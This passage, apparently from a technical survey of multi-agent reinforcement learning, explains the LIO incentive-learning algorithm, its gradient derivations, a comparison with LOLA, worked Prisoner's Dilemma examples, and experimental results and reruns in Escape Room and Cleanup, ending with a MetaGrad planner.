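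Here eⱼ(t) is player j's extrinsic reward and gᵢⱼ(t) is the incentive player j receives from player i. That incentive depends on player i's observation, the actions of all other players, and ηᵢ, the parameters of player i's incentive function. Recipients cannot refuse an incentive.

Player j's policy πⱼ has parameters θⱼ. After the training episode, in which it observed oⱼ(t) and took action aⱼ(t), its parameters become

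θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ Gⱼ(t) ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ(t) | oⱼ(t)), with Gⱼ(t) = rⱼ(t) + γ rⱼ(t+1) + γ² rⱼ(t+2) + …

This is the naive learner's rule with incentives added to the reward, where β is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. A hat marks anything that comes after the update. Because Gⱼ includes the incentives, θ̂ⱼ depends on every other player's η.

Player i then chooses ηᵢ to maximise

E( Σₜ γᵗ êᵢ(t) ) − α Σₜ γᵗ Σ_{j≠i} |gᵢⱼ(t)|.

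The expectation Eᵢ is player i's discounted extrinsic reward under the updated policies, estimated from the test episode. It excludes the incentives player i receives, because player i's policy already learns from them. The sum after α is the total incentive player i gave in the training episode, in the same units as the rewards, and α sets how heavily that total counts.

The charge is easy to differentiate, since player i knows its own incentive function. The effect on Eᵢ runs through the recipients' learning, and the chain rule follows it there:

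∇_{ηᵢ} Eᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} (∇_{ηᵢ} θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇_{θ̂ⱼ} Eᵢ

For each recipient j, the rule multiplies how the payments moved the recipient's parameters by how those parameters affect the giver's extrinsic reward. The training episode supplies

∇_{ηᵢ} θ̂ⱼ = β Σₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ(t) | oⱼ(t)) (∇_{ηᵢ} Gⱼ(t))ᵀ,

and the test episode supplies an estimate of

∇_{θ̂ⱼ} Eᵢ = E( ∇ log π̂ⱼ(âⱼ | ôⱼ) Qᵢ(ŝ, â) ),

where Qᵢ(ŝ, â) is the discounted extrinsic reward that player i can expect from the moment the players take the joint action â in state ŝ. The giver needs the recipients' policies and must know that they learn by policy gradient, but it does not need the rules of the game, because sampled play stands in for them.

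The matrix ∇_{ηᵢ} θ̂ⱼ has an entry for every pairing of an incentive parameter with a policy parameter, which is too many to store for all but small neural networks. Yang and colleagues avoid building it by keeping the recipient's update as a formula in ηᵢ, not just its numerical result, and using automatic differentiation to work back through the update to the incentive function.

### A payment for pulling the lever

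A simplified Escape Room with a single decision shows what the two episodes contribute. Player 1 always heads for the door. Player 2 either pulls the lever, for a reward of −1, or stays where it is. Player 1 gets 10 if the lever is down and −1 if it is not. Player 1 also gives player 2 a reward of x for pulling and y for staying. Player 2 pulls with probability p = e^θ / (1 + e^θ), where θ is its only parameter. Suppose p = 0.25 and player 2's learning rate is 0.1.

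If player 2 pulls in the training episode, its parameter moves to

θ̂ = θ + 0.1 × 0.75 × (x − 1),

so one more unit of x would have moved θ̂ up by 0.075. If it stays put, θ̂ = θ − 0.1 × 0.25 × y, and one more unit of y would have moved θ̂ down by 0.025.

Player 1's expected extrinsic reward in the test episode is 11p̂ − 1. While p̂ is still close to 0.25, this reward rises with θ̂ at a rate of about 0.1875 × 11 ≈ 2.06. The gradient for x after a pull is therefore 0.075 × 2.06 ≈ 0.155, and the gradient for y after staying put is −0.025 × 2.06 ≈ −0.052. Player 2 pulls in one training episode out of four, so the average gradient per iteration is +0.039 for x and −0.039 for y. On average, Player 1 learns to increase the reward for pulling as fast as it decreases the reward for staying put.

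As with Baumann and colleagues' planner, neither number depends on the size of the payment, so player 1 gets a clear signal to raise x even when it is too small to make pulling worthwhile.

The signal depends on player 2 sometimes pulling the lever. At p = 0.01, the average gradient for x falls from 0.039 to about 0.0001. Yang and colleagues therefore make each player pick its action uniformly at random with probability ε. They start ε high and lower it during training, but never to zero. The floor was 0.3 in the three-player Escape Room and 0.01 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

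### Why the players play a second episode

Online cross-validation means updating on one sample of experience and judging the update on the next. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) used it to let a single agent tune its own learning settings, such as the discount factor, while it trained on Atari games. The agent updates its policy with the current settings, plays on, and then adjusts the settings according to how well the updated policy did. LIO has the same structure but splits the roles between players. The settings are the rewards player i gives player j, the policy that changes is player j's, and the score is player i's extrinsic reward.

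The giver cannot get that score from the training episode alone, because the players produced that episode before anyone had learned from the incentives. It could skip the test episode by using importance sampling, which reweights the training episode's results by how much more or less likely the updated policies make them. When Yang and colleagues tried this in the asymmetric Escape Room, the giver's reward was lower and more variable, and the giver offered a larger incentive than was needed to get the other player to move.

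Reusing the episode creates the same flaw as in Baumann and colleagues' published program, which also computes both factors of its update from the same play. In a one-decision game, the payment for the chosen action goes up whenever the giver's reward is positive, whichever action that was. With a separate test episode, the recipient draws a fresh action, and the product of the two factors averages out to the correct gradient. This may well be why the one-episode version overpaid, although Yang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a separate episode measures the impact of the incentives more accurately.

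This doubles the amount of play needed per policy update. In the published algorithm, the policies learn only from the training episode, and the next iteration begins with new play.

LIO also looks only one learning step ahead. Xu and colleagues describe how the settings affect today's parameters through every earlier update, and they approximate this full dependence with a running trace that fades at an adjustable rate. If the trace fades completely at each step, only the latest update counts, which they say "may often be sufficient". LIO uses this one-step version, so it credits a reward only for what the recipient's next update achieves. This misses benefits that appear only after many updates, for example when the recipient must learn to walk to the river before it can learn to clean. Yang and colleagues suggest holding the incentive function fixed while the recipients take several learning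 steps and then differentiating through all of them, but they leave this to future work.

### Keeping the payments out of the policy

Yang and colleagues keep the function that rewards other players separate from the policy. They do this mainly because, if the rewards were an extra output of the policy and trained with it, policy gradient would again miss the delayed benefit of giving them.

This separation also lets LIO put the penalty for giving rewards in the incentive function's objective alone. If the penalty were part of the reward that the policy learns from, the policy would learn to avoid situations that lead to giving rewards, although it does not choose those rewards. In Escape Room, for example, if a player rewarded others for pulling the lever each time it reached the door, it could come to value the door less. The drawback is that the policy is not trained to find ways of playing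 that require smaller rewards.

The incentive function is a neural network that takes the player's observation and the other players' actions as input. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues reduce the action input to which players fired a cleaning beam. The network has one output per player, and a sigmoid function limits each output to between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the result by a maximum reward, R_max, and sets the player's reward to itself to zero.

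R_max, the ceiling on incentives, was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup. Yang and colleagues chose these values so that an incentive could outweigh any penalty or lost opportunity that cooperation brings. This requires knowing, before training starts, roughly how much reward a player loses by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a recipient needs an incentive of a little over 1, so a ceiling of 3 is high enough. If all the payoffs were tripled, the required incentive would exceed the ceiling, and no amount of learning could reach it. Altmann and colleagues found that LIO cooperated under the original payoffs and did worse once they rescaled them. They attribute this to LIO's learned incentives being tied to the absolute size of the rewards. A large enough rescaling would cause this kind of failure through the ceiling alone, but a smaller one can also cause trouble,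 because incentives that are still growing take longer to reach a higher threshold.

Because rewards cannot go below zero, LIO players can reward others or withhold reward, but cannot fine them. This bound does not stop a player from using small rewards to get others to do burdensome work, and Yang and colleagues list the use of incentive functions to exploit others as an open problem.

### One term per recipient

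The chain-rule sum has one term for each recipient, and each term involves only the giver and that recipient, so a giver's computation grows in proportion to the number of recipients. A reviewer of the paper worried that the nested optimisation would become inefficient with more players, and noted that the largest experiment had only three. Yang and colleagues then added a five-player Escape Room, ER(5, 3), which LIO also solved.

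Growth is linear for one giver, but if all N players give, there are N(N − 1) giver–recipient pairs, which is 6 for three players, 20 for five and 90 for ten. The estimates also get harder, because every recipient's term uses the same test-episode reward of the giver, and that reward depends on what all the other recipients happened to do. With more recipients, there is more chance variation to average away before a giver can tell whose change of behaviour helped it. A run with five players, three of them at the lever, is a mild test of this.

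### How LIO differs from LOLA

Like LOLA, LIO differentiates through another agent's learning step. A LOLA agent can shape that learning only through its own moves, which also affect its own reward in the game. A LIO player can choose the moves that suit it best and influence others by giving them rewards.

The two methods also make different use of the look-ahead. For small steps, LOLA's objective V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) is about V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. Differentiating this with respect to θ₁ gives

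∇₁V₁ + (∇₁Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁ + (∇₂∇₁V₁)ᵀ Δθ₂.

The first of these terms is the naive learner's gradient. The term with ∇₁Δθ₂ shapes the opponent's learning by moving agent 1 towards play that makes the opponent's next step helpful. The term with ∇₂∇₁V₁ accounts for how the opponent's step changes the value of agent 1's own moves. Foerster and colleagues dropped this last term to concentrate on the shaping and left its effect to later work, although in general it is not zero. The corresponding term in LIO, the derivative of ∇_{θⱼ}Eᵢ with respect to ηᵢ, is zero because the rewards a player gives appear in neither its own extrinsic reward nor its own policy update.

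LOLA's main weakness remains even when the extra term is kept. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) found in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that the shaping part can push agents away from points where neither has any reason to move. In their example, two riders on a tandem face opposite ways and push with forces x and y. One tries to minimise the loss (x + y)² − 2x and the other (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1. Each LOLA rider pushes harder, expecting the other to give way, and with a learning rate of 0.1 they end up at x + y = 4/3. Their combined loss rises from 0 to about 0.9. Letcher and colleagues also tried LookAhead, a rule without the shaping part. It stays at such points but mostly defects in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping, adjusts the amount of shaping at each step, which keeps both LOLA's tit-for-tat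 and LookAhead's stability.

LOLA runs into trouble in the tandem game because it falsely assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. LIO makes the same assumption about other players' policies, but between LIO players it is true, because each policy takes a plain policy-gradient step on the reward it receives, and the other players differentiate through that step. LIO ignores, however, that the recipient also has an incentive function, which is changing too.

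LIO also differs from LOLA in timing. A LOLA agent predicts the opponent's next step, and its prediction varies with parameters that the opponent has not seen yet. Letcher and colleagues call this inaccurate. A LIO giver waits until the recipients have updated and then measures the result in the test episode. In their 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues criticize Baumann and colleagues' planner because, like LOLA, it anticipates the players' updates without checking what the incentives did.

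*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three limitations of LOLA: it requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, it relies on second derivatives that are noisy when estimated from samples, and it accounts for only the immediate effect on the opponent's next update. LIO avoids the noisy second derivatives because the incentive network it differentiates is known exactly, but it shares the other two limitations.

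### The Prisoner's Dilemma by hand

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO players converge to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs −1, −3, 0, −2. They assume that the game repeats forever, that the players do not react to earlier rounds, and that every gradient is exact. θ₁ and θ₂ are the players' probabilities of cooperating, and player 1's incentive function consists of two numbers, η_C for when player 2 cooperates and η_D for when player 2 defects.

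Player 2's gradient for a single round is η_C − η_D − 1, as before. Summing over all rounds multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ), so with a policy step size a, player 2's update is

θ₂ ← θ₂ + a/(1 − γ) × (η_C − η_D − 1).

Cooperation rises only if the reward for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by more than 1. A reward of 2 for cooperating does not raise cooperation if the same player also gives 1.5 for defecting.

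Player 1 gains 2 per round for each unit of θ₂, whatever it does itself. If it receives payments from player 2, they depend on its own action and so drop out of this derivative. With an incentive step size b, the chain rule gives

η_C ← η_C + 2ab/(1 − γ)², η_D ← η_D − 2ab/(1 − γ)².

The increments are constant regardless of the current policies or payments, so the gap between η_C and η_D grows steadily, eventually passes 1 and keeps growing. Player 2 does the same for player 1, and the two processes do not affect each other.

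Suppose a = 0.001, b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the two incentives start out equal, and both players initially cooperate half the time. Each update raises η_C by 0.02 and lowers η_D by 0.02, so the gap η_C − η_D grows by 0.04. Player 2's probability of cooperating changes by 0.01 × (gap − 1).

| Updates so far | Gap, η_C − η_D | Probability of cooperating | Each player's extrinsic payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
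| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −1.58 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.37 | −1.63 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 0.49 | −1.51 |
| 75 | 3.00 | 0.86 | −1.14 |
| 82 | 3.28 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

For about 25 updates the players learn to defect more, just as naive learners would, while the gap is still too small to favor cooperation. Cooperation then rises, returning to its starting level after about 50 updates and reaching 1 after 82. Stopping the run at update 25 would make the payments look ineffective.

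The argument holds only if both players can give rewards. If only player 1 can, player 1 ends up defecting while player 2 cooperates in return for rewards.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof does not deduct the rewards a player gives from that player's own reward. With the numbers above, and player 2 cooperating half the time, raising η_C by one unit increases player 1's predicted reward by 0.2, but player 1 gives away an expected 5 more in discounted rewards. If these were deducted in full, the deduction would be twenty-five times the gain, and η_C would shrink instead of growing. The mismatch arises because the giver counts the gain from a single small learning step but the deduction for all the rewards it gives. Yang and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma experiment makes no deduction, like the proof, but their other experiments do. Without a deduction, nothing limits the rewards, and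 in the exact equations they grow forever.

The proof also lets η_D go negative, which makes it a fine for defecting, but LIO's networks cannot produce negative payments. How much this matters depends on where the incentives start. If both start at 1.5, the middle of the permitted range, η_D does not reach zero until update 75, long after cooperation has begun to recover. If both start at zero, η_D stays there, so the gap between them grows by 0.02 per update. Cooperation then falls for 50 updates instead of 25, from 0.50 to about 0.25, before it recovers.

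How far cooperation falls before the turn matters because the proof treats the probability of cooperating as a freely adjustable number. LIO's policies are neural networks with a softmax output, and such a policy changes more and more slowly as a probability nears 0 or 1. A one-parameter policy of the kind in the lever example shows the effect. Working through the same updates with it, and treating the steps as small, gives this relation between the gap G and the probability p:

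p = p₀ − (1 − γ)/(8b) × (1 − (1 − G)²),

where p₀ is the starting probability. The lowest point comes at G = 1, where cooperation has dropped by (1 − γ)/(8b), or 0.125 with the numbers above. Players who start at 0.5 recover. Players who start at 0.1 do not: their probability of cooperating sinks towards zero, both the policy and the incentive gradients fade with it, and the gap stalls at about 0.55. The policy step a does not appear in the formula. What decides the outcome is whether the incentives learn fast enough, and for a start at 0.5 the incentive step b has to be larger than 0.025.

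Convergence therefore depends on a condition missing from the proposition. In the experiments, early random play and a bonus for unpredictable policies help keep the players from settling into defection before the incentives have grown. Yang and colleagues also train the incentive function with the Adam optimizer, as Baumann and colleagues' code does, so tiny gradients slow its training less.

The proof's remaining idealisation is that gradients are exact, so each player can calculate how the rewards it gives change its partner's next step and how that step affects its own return. Real LIO players estimate both from an episode of five rounds, and in some iterations chance alone will move the rewards in the wrong direction. The proof does not establish how often this can happen before cooperation falls too far to recover. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LIO players that learned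 from sampled play also ended close to mutual cooperation.

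## What LIO agents achieved in experiments

Yang and colleagues trained pairs of LIO agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma in 20 runs. Each run had 60,000 episodes of five rounds, as much training as Foerster and colleagues gave LOLA agents. Before each move, an agent saw what both had done in the previous round. The pair's joint extrinsic reward came close to −2 a round, the value of mutual cooperation, whereas naive learners end near −4. This equals the score that Foerster and colleagues published for LOLA with gradients estimated from play and is close to their score for LOLA with exact gradients.

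This game was easy because both players could give incentives without a penalty. In Escape Room, the giver is penalized, and the players must also work out who does the unpleasant part.

### Escape Room

The two players in ER(2, 1) follow identical rules. Each would like to leave with 10 while the other loses 1 at the lever, so they have to settle into different roles while they are still learning to give incentives. Over 20 runs, LIO players came close to the best collective return of 9 in ER(2, 1) and 8 in ER(3, 2). In ER(5, 3), where two players can leave with 10 each and three lose 1, they reached the best possible 17. These optimal values count only extrinsic reward, but incentives would cancel out anyway because whatever one player receives comes out of another's total. LIO players that estimated each other's policies from their moves, instead of reading them directly, also solved the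 two smaller games, but more slowly.

Agents using the rival methods could also give reward to other players. In one version of policy gradient, an extra action sent a fixed amount (2, 1.5 or 1.1) to another player and deducted the same amount from the sender. In another, players could send any amount up to 2. LOLA agents got the same two options. Yang and colleagues searched for good learning rates and exploration settings separately for each method.

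The experiments also included the asymmetric game, where the giver is the player who can leave and sees the other's move before choosing its own. The other player is a plain policy-gradient learner. This game had an additional baseline, a slow learner that keeps its way of giving fixed for many episodes while the recipient learns, then plays some test episodes and makes a single update from its average extrinsic reward in them. This comes close to the ideal procedure of letting the recipients settle before judging the payments, but it needs a recipient that learns fast, so the slow learner was paired with a simple Q-learner that stores its estimates in a table.

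| Method | How it can reward others | ER(2, 1) and ER(3, 2) | Asymmetric game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Not at all | Negative collective return | The recipient stays put and the giver keeps losing |
| Policy gradient with a give-reward action | Fixed amount, or any amount up to 2 | Succeeds in some runs, with large differences between runs | No cooperation |
| LOLA with a give-reward action | Fixed amount, or any amount up to 2 | Succeeds in some runs, with large differences between runs | Cooperation in 2 of 20 runs |
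| Slow learner | Fixed amount | Not suited to this game | Improves gradually |
| LIO | Learned incentive function, up to 2 per recipient | Close to the optimum | Quickly close to the optimum of 9 |

In the asymmetric game, the policy-gradient and LOLA givers had only the fixed amount.

A reward of 2 is twice what a player loses by pulling the lever, so the competing methods could give enough. Most of them lacked a reliable way to learn when giving benefits the giver. The slow learner had one, but it gets only one piece of feedback for every long stretch of play. Its result is hard to compare directly with LIO's because its recipient used a different learning rule. LIO's one-episode variant also performed worse than the full method.

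LIO players learned to reward each other for cooperating. Yang and colleagues called a player a cooperator if its final policy favoured the lever and a winner if it favoured the door, then examined the rewards each had received during training. Cooperators had received rewards for pulling the lever and almost nothing for other moves. A reviewer noticed that in ER(3, 2) winners seemed to get about as much as cooperators for pulling the lever. The researchers replied that by episode 50,000 the winners' rewards had fallen to zero, while cooperators still got between 0.5 and 1.

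That is less than the 1 a player loses by pulling. The result was similar in the asymmetric game, where the recipient's average total, including incentives, was between −1 and 0, so it would have done better by staying at the start. Yang and colleagues explain that the incentives need not stay above 1 throughout training. Once the recipient has learned to favour the lever and its random exploration has faded, it may not go back to staying put, even if the incentive no longer makes up for the loss. Part of LIO's success in Escape Room therefore depends on recipients exploring too little to discover that pulling the lever now leaves them worse off.

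### Cleanup

For Cleanup, Yang and colleagues ran each method five times with two players. The 10 by 10 map is harsher than the 7 by 7 one because apples grow back with a probability setting of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and growth stops at a waste level of 0.4 instead of 0.6. All players learned by actor-critic, a policy gradient method in which a second network estimates future reward and the policy learns from the difference between the outcome and that estimate.

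The researchers compared LIO with plain actor-critic players, actor-critic players that could send rewards, and inequity-averse players, whose reward falls when they earn more than the other player. To get an approximate upper limit on performance, they trained a single controller to move both players and maximise their total reward.

On both maps, LIO players earned clearly more extrinsic reward than the plain and inequity-averse players and approached the score of the single controller. They did this by dividing the labour, with one player staying at the river to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and gave the cleaner incentive rewards. Late in training, incentive rewards went only from harvester to cleaner.

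Two selfish learners still get some apples in this game. Plain actor-critic players learned to clean, but then both competed for the apples. In the study's accompanying videos, titled *Learning to Incentive Other Learning Agents*, inequity-averse players cooperate to some extent without quite specialising. The incentives improve on the selfish learners' results by stopping the players from doing the same job at the same time. In Escape Room, by contrast, selfish learners get nothing.

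### What the smaller Cleanup leaves out

Yang and colleagues argue that fixing every player's orientation makes the dilemma harder. That is probably true for selfish players, but the restriction may make LIO's task easier, because there are fewer actions to learn and a player's position is a good indication of whether it is doing its share.

In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) restored the agents' ability to rotate, and LIO then failed to learn efficient policies on either of the small maps. On the 7 by 7 map, nearly all the other methods came close to the best score, including plain actor-critic agents. Two-player Cleanup with rotation therefore seems to be barely a dilemma, at least on the smallest map, and LIO did worse there than methods that offer no incentives. Hua and colleagues found LIO unstable even with the fixed orientation. They were comparing LIO with their own method,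 a central planner that learns taxes and subsidies, so they had less reason than LIO's inventors to tune it well. Still, their Escape Room results match the original ones apart from some fluctuation, which suggests that their implementation of LIO worked.

Removing the tagging beam stopped agents from using it to punish each other or fight over apples. In the original game, a harvester can knock out a rival for a while, and this competition could disrupt a division of labour that incentives had produced.

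Both players also see the whole map at every step, so a harvester among the apples can see whether the cleaner is clearing waste from the river and reward it accordingly. On a larger map with a limited field of view, the harvester would often have to decide on rewards without knowing what the cleaner was doing. Yang and colleagues did not test LIO in such a setting.

The number of players may matter most. A player who cleans in a two-player game can expect to pick perhaps half of the apples that result, but only about a fifth in a game of five. Getting harvesters to reward cleaning also becomes harder. With two players, the harvester who rewards cleaning collects everything that the reward brings. With three or four harvesters, each would rather let another give the reward, so rewarding becomes a social dilemma too. ER(5, 3) contains a small version of this problem, because two players exit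 and each could rely on the other to give the rewards. LIO solved it, but the benefit of pulling a lever in that game is large and immediate.

Because of these changes, the experiments provide little evidence about the five-player game that Hughes and colleagues built. They do show that LIO can produce a near-optimal division of labour between two players who see everything and whose roles depend on where they stand.

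### Paying for missed shots

Yang and colleagues tested what a harvester had learned to reward by pairing it, at intervals during training, with three scripted players. One moved around the river without cleaning, one cleaned up waste, and one fired the cleaning beam but missed. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 training episodes, the harvester rewarded the successful cleaner much more than the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses as well.

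A reviewer asked why. Yang and colleagues think the harvester may have "forgotten" the difference because it no longer needed it, since by then its real partner cleaned successfully all the time.

The learning rule makes this plausible. The incentive function receives a signal that a player has fired its cleaning beam, but it has to infer from the image whether the shot hit anything. It learns only from situations that occur in training. If the partner never misses, neither the expected gain from giving a reward nor the penalty for giving it changes how much the harvester would reward a miss. That amount can then drift as a side effect of other changes to the network.

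As a remedy, Yang and colleagues suggest that all players explore more, so that each keeps making mistakes and the others have to keep giving the right incentives. In Cleanup, each player acted at random in at least 5% of steps, or two or three steps of a 50-step episode. In Escape Room, where the incentives stayed correct, the minimum was 10% for two players and 30% for three. This suggests that more exploration may help, but the games differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not report a Cleanup run with more exploration.

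More exploration also makes players deviate more often from their intended moves. With a 30% exploration floor and three actions, even a player whose policy has fully settled on one action takes it only 80% of the time. Three such players all make their intended moves in about half of steps.

Rewarding the wrong action may also disrupt cooperation that players have already learned. Around episode 30,000 on the 7 by 7 map, one player temporarily stopped cleaning after doing so consistently. Yang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because a player may change its behaviour if it receives a reward for a wrong action. If the scripted tests come from the same run, rewards for missed shots are an unlikely cause, because the harvester was still giving much larger rewards for hits at that point.

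### What the reviewers doubted

The NeurIPS reviewers of Yang and colleagues' paper liked the method but questioned whether the experiments were extensive enough. One asked for tests of Cleanup with five or seven players and a comparison with Social Influence, a method that rewards an agent for actions that change what others do. The researchers added the five-player Escape Room instead of a larger Cleanup, and the reviewer raised the score.

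Yang and colleagues compared LIO with Social Influence indirectly because the code for Social Influence was not public. In the original five-player Cleanup, inequity-averse agents had scored about 250 after 160 million steps, whereas Social Influence had scored 200 after 300 million. Since LIO beat inequity-averse agents in the two-player game, the team inferred that it would also compare well with Social Influence if both used the same underlying learning algorithm.

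The inference combines rankings from two different games, and a method that does better with five players may not do better with two. Hua and colleagues later compared the methods directly and found the opposite ranking. On the two small maps with rotation, a method from the Social Influence work came close to the best score on the smaller map and did much better than inequity aversion on the larger one, while LIO learned no efficient policy on either.

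Another reviewer asked for a systematic test of the penalty agents incur for giving incentives. The reviewer suspected that winners and cooperators take on distinct roles because this penalty becomes large for the cooperators, and predicted that a lower penalty would blur the roles and reduce the collective return. Yang and colleagues agree that the results are sensitive to the penalty. If it is too high, incentives shrink to zero before agents learn what effect they have. With no penalty, agents may give incentives that serve no purpose.

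They report that charge weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, and they used 0.0001 in Cleanup. In Escape Room, they set the weight to 1 but trained the charge with a separate Adam optimiser, at a tenth of the gain's learning rate. Because Adam rescales gradients, the ratio of the two learning rates matters much more there than the weight. They did not publish a sweep over different charges, so the range of workable values is unclear.

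### Reruns by other groups

Other researchers reproduced the division of labour between LIO players on the original 7 by 7 map in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023). In that version, one player starts in the river and the other near the apples, so their starting positions already hint at who should do what.

*Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) describes a similar outcome on the 10 by 10 map, with two differences from the original account. The cleaner also rewarded the harvester, who was already collecting apples and needed no incentive, and the amount of waste the cleaner cleared varied a great deal. The reviewer would expect such unnecessary rewards when the penalty for giving them is low. But Yang and colleagues had found that these rewards disappeared late in training, so a difference in settings or training length could also explain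 them.

LIO has done less well in comparisons across more games. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) compares it with LASE, a method in which players give others part of their reward, in four sequential social dilemmas, including Cleanup and the Coin Game. LASE did significantly better than LIO. The paper also tests LASE with eight players on a larger Cleanup map. Hua and colleagues tested their planner with five players on a map of 18 by 25 squares, but compared it only with the rivals that had scaled better on the small maps, which excluded LIO. LIO's five-player result therefore still comes from Escape Room.

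Two studies from Istanbul Technical University test LIO's robustness most directly, both in Cleanup. In the master's thesis *Analysis of meta-gradient incentive algorithm for cooperative behavior in social dilemma problems*, Vanlıoğlu (2022) looked for the settings to which LIO is most sensitive. In *Empirical Robustness Analysis of Learning to Incentivize Other Self-interested Agents*, Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2025) then examined LIO under three kinds of change.

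The designer builds prior knowledge into the incentive function. In the original Cleanup experiments, this probably includes a signal showing which agent has fired a cleaning beam. Without it, the giver would have to learn which of the other player's actions matter.

They also randomised the players' starting positions, and could give the two players unequal potential to incentivise each other. When one player no longer starts at the river and the other by the apples, the map offers fewer clues about which role each should take.

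Finally, they froze the incentive functions after training and reset the players' exploration, so that the players acted more randomly again. If a frozen incentive function has captured what the other player should do, cooperation ought to survive or recover.

Guresti and colleagues found that LIO is sensitive to all of these settings and does not reliably produce incentives that keep the players' behaviour stable once the incentives stop changing.

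Forgetting about missed shots may help explain why frozen incentives failed. An incentive function that has adapted to a partner who always cleans well is no longer suited to teaching one who has started to explore again. While both agents keep learning, the giver can correct its rewards as the recipient's mistakes reappear, which is impossible once the incentive function is frozen. A LIO agent that met a new partner after training would face much the same difficulty.

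Frozen incentives can work in this game, though. In *IQ-Flow*, the same researchers, Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2023), introduced a planner that learns incentives from recorded play. They report that players who learned two-player Cleanup with an incentive function trained beforehand did significantly better than players who shared the total reward. But IQ-Flow's planner aims to raise the reward of the whole group and does not have to earn anything itself, so the comparison leaves open whether LIO's instability comes from its learning rule or from each giver rewarding only what benefits itself.

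## A planner for longer games: learning incentives through the players' updates

In MetaGrad, a planner, rather than the players, uses LIO's learning rule. The planner counts every player's reward, as Baumann and colleagues' planner does, unlike a LIO player. It estimates the effect of its payments from sampled play, so it needs no payoff table.

### What the planner maximises

Let η be the parameters of the planner's incentive function and θᵢ those of player i's policy. The planner maximises

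J = E( R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ) − ψ,

where Rₜ is the players' total extrinsic reward at step t and ψ is the cost of the incentives. In Escape Room, ψ is simply the sum of all payments. Yang and colleagues train the planner and the players together in a loop:

1. Each player takes a policy-gradient step on the extrinsic reward and incentives from the latest episode.
2. The players play a new episode with their updated policies.
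3. The planner adjusts η in the direction that would have raised the total extrinsic reward in the new episode, less the cost.
4. The new episode becomes the latest one, and the loop starts again.

With θ̂ᵢ for player i's updated parameters, the gradient in step 3 is

∇_η J = Σᵢ (∇_η θ̂ᵢ)ᵀ ∇_{θ̂ᵢ} J − ∇_η ψ.

As in LIO, each term multiplies the payments' effect on one player's parameters by the effect of those parameters on the giver's objective. The planner needs access to the players' parameters and gradients to calculate this.

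The planner learns from the reward in the episode after the payments, so deducting payments from that reward would count the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues therefore differentiate the cost ψ directly, and subtract the payments from the planner's score only when they test it. In Escape Room, they use a separate optimiser for the cost, with a learning rate about one thirteenth of the rate for the gain.

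The equations allow the players to take several updates before each planner update, but every experiment uses one. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues argue that the players may not need to adapt fully to a payment scheme before the planner updates it, even if that were practical. Their reasons are that only the final scheme matters and that the players' best response to an unfinished scheme does not necessarily show how to improve it. Later tests by other researchers cast doubt on this argument.

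### Using each episode twice

In LIO, players run two episodes per iteration and learn from only one. MetaGrad uses every episode twice, first to measure the effect of the last incentives and then to compute the players' next update. The players' policies do not change between the two uses, so the episode is still a fair sample of how they play. For the same number of policy updates, MetaGrad needs about half as many episodes as LIO.

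The reuse does not bring back the bias that affects programs with a single episode, because each planner update takes ∇_η θ̂ᵢ from the episode the players learned from and ∇_{θ̂ᵢ} J from the one they played afterwards.

### The clipped gradient

Gradients estimated from play are noisy, and one large step in a bad direction can undo a lot of learning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common refinement of policy gradient, guards against this. It computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once the ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, moving it further out does not improve the training objective.

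Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to the planner. The players' updated policies depend on η, so the planner can treat J as an ordinary reinforcement learning objective that happens to have η as its adjustable parameters:

∇_η J ≈ E( ∇_η log π(a | s) × A ) − ∇_η ψ

Here π is the players' joint policy after their update, and A, the advantage, is how much better the planner did after joint action a in state s than it had predicted. The appendix shows that the derivation behind PPO still holds when η replaces the policy parameters.

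In standard PPO, the ratio is 1 at the first step on a new episode, so clipping matters only if the learner takes more steps on the same data. For Cleanup, the hyperparameter search gave an ε of about 0.017, which clips the ratio to a very narrow range. The Escape Room settings list no ε, so the planner there probably used the plain gradient.

### One price per kind of action

A LIO player's network has one output per recipient, whereas the MetaGrad planner's has one per kind of action. In Escape Room, the planner's three outputs are payments between 0 and 2 for going to the lever, to the start and to the door. Players who make the same move get the same payment. In Cleanup, the three outputs are payments for firing the cleaning beam, collecting apples and doing anything else.

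The output layer is therefore the same size for two players as for ten, but the input still grows because the network sees every player's position and move. The learning problem is also smaller, because the planner only has to learn what a lever pull should earn, and every pull by any player provides evidence about that number. With ten players, the planner's gradient has ten terms, whereas ten LIO players who all reward one another form 90 giver–recipient pairs.

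The drawback is that the planner cannot reward two players differently for the same move. If players differ in how much they lose by cooperating, the shared reward has to cover the largest loss, and the other players get more than they need. This problem does not arise in Escape Room, where every player loses 1 at the lever.

### Results in Escape Room and Cleanup

In ER(n, m), the best outcome has n − m players leaving with 10 each, while m players lose 1 each at the lever and the planner pays each of them 1 + e, where e is a small margin. The planner's best score is

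10(n − m) − m − m(1 + e).

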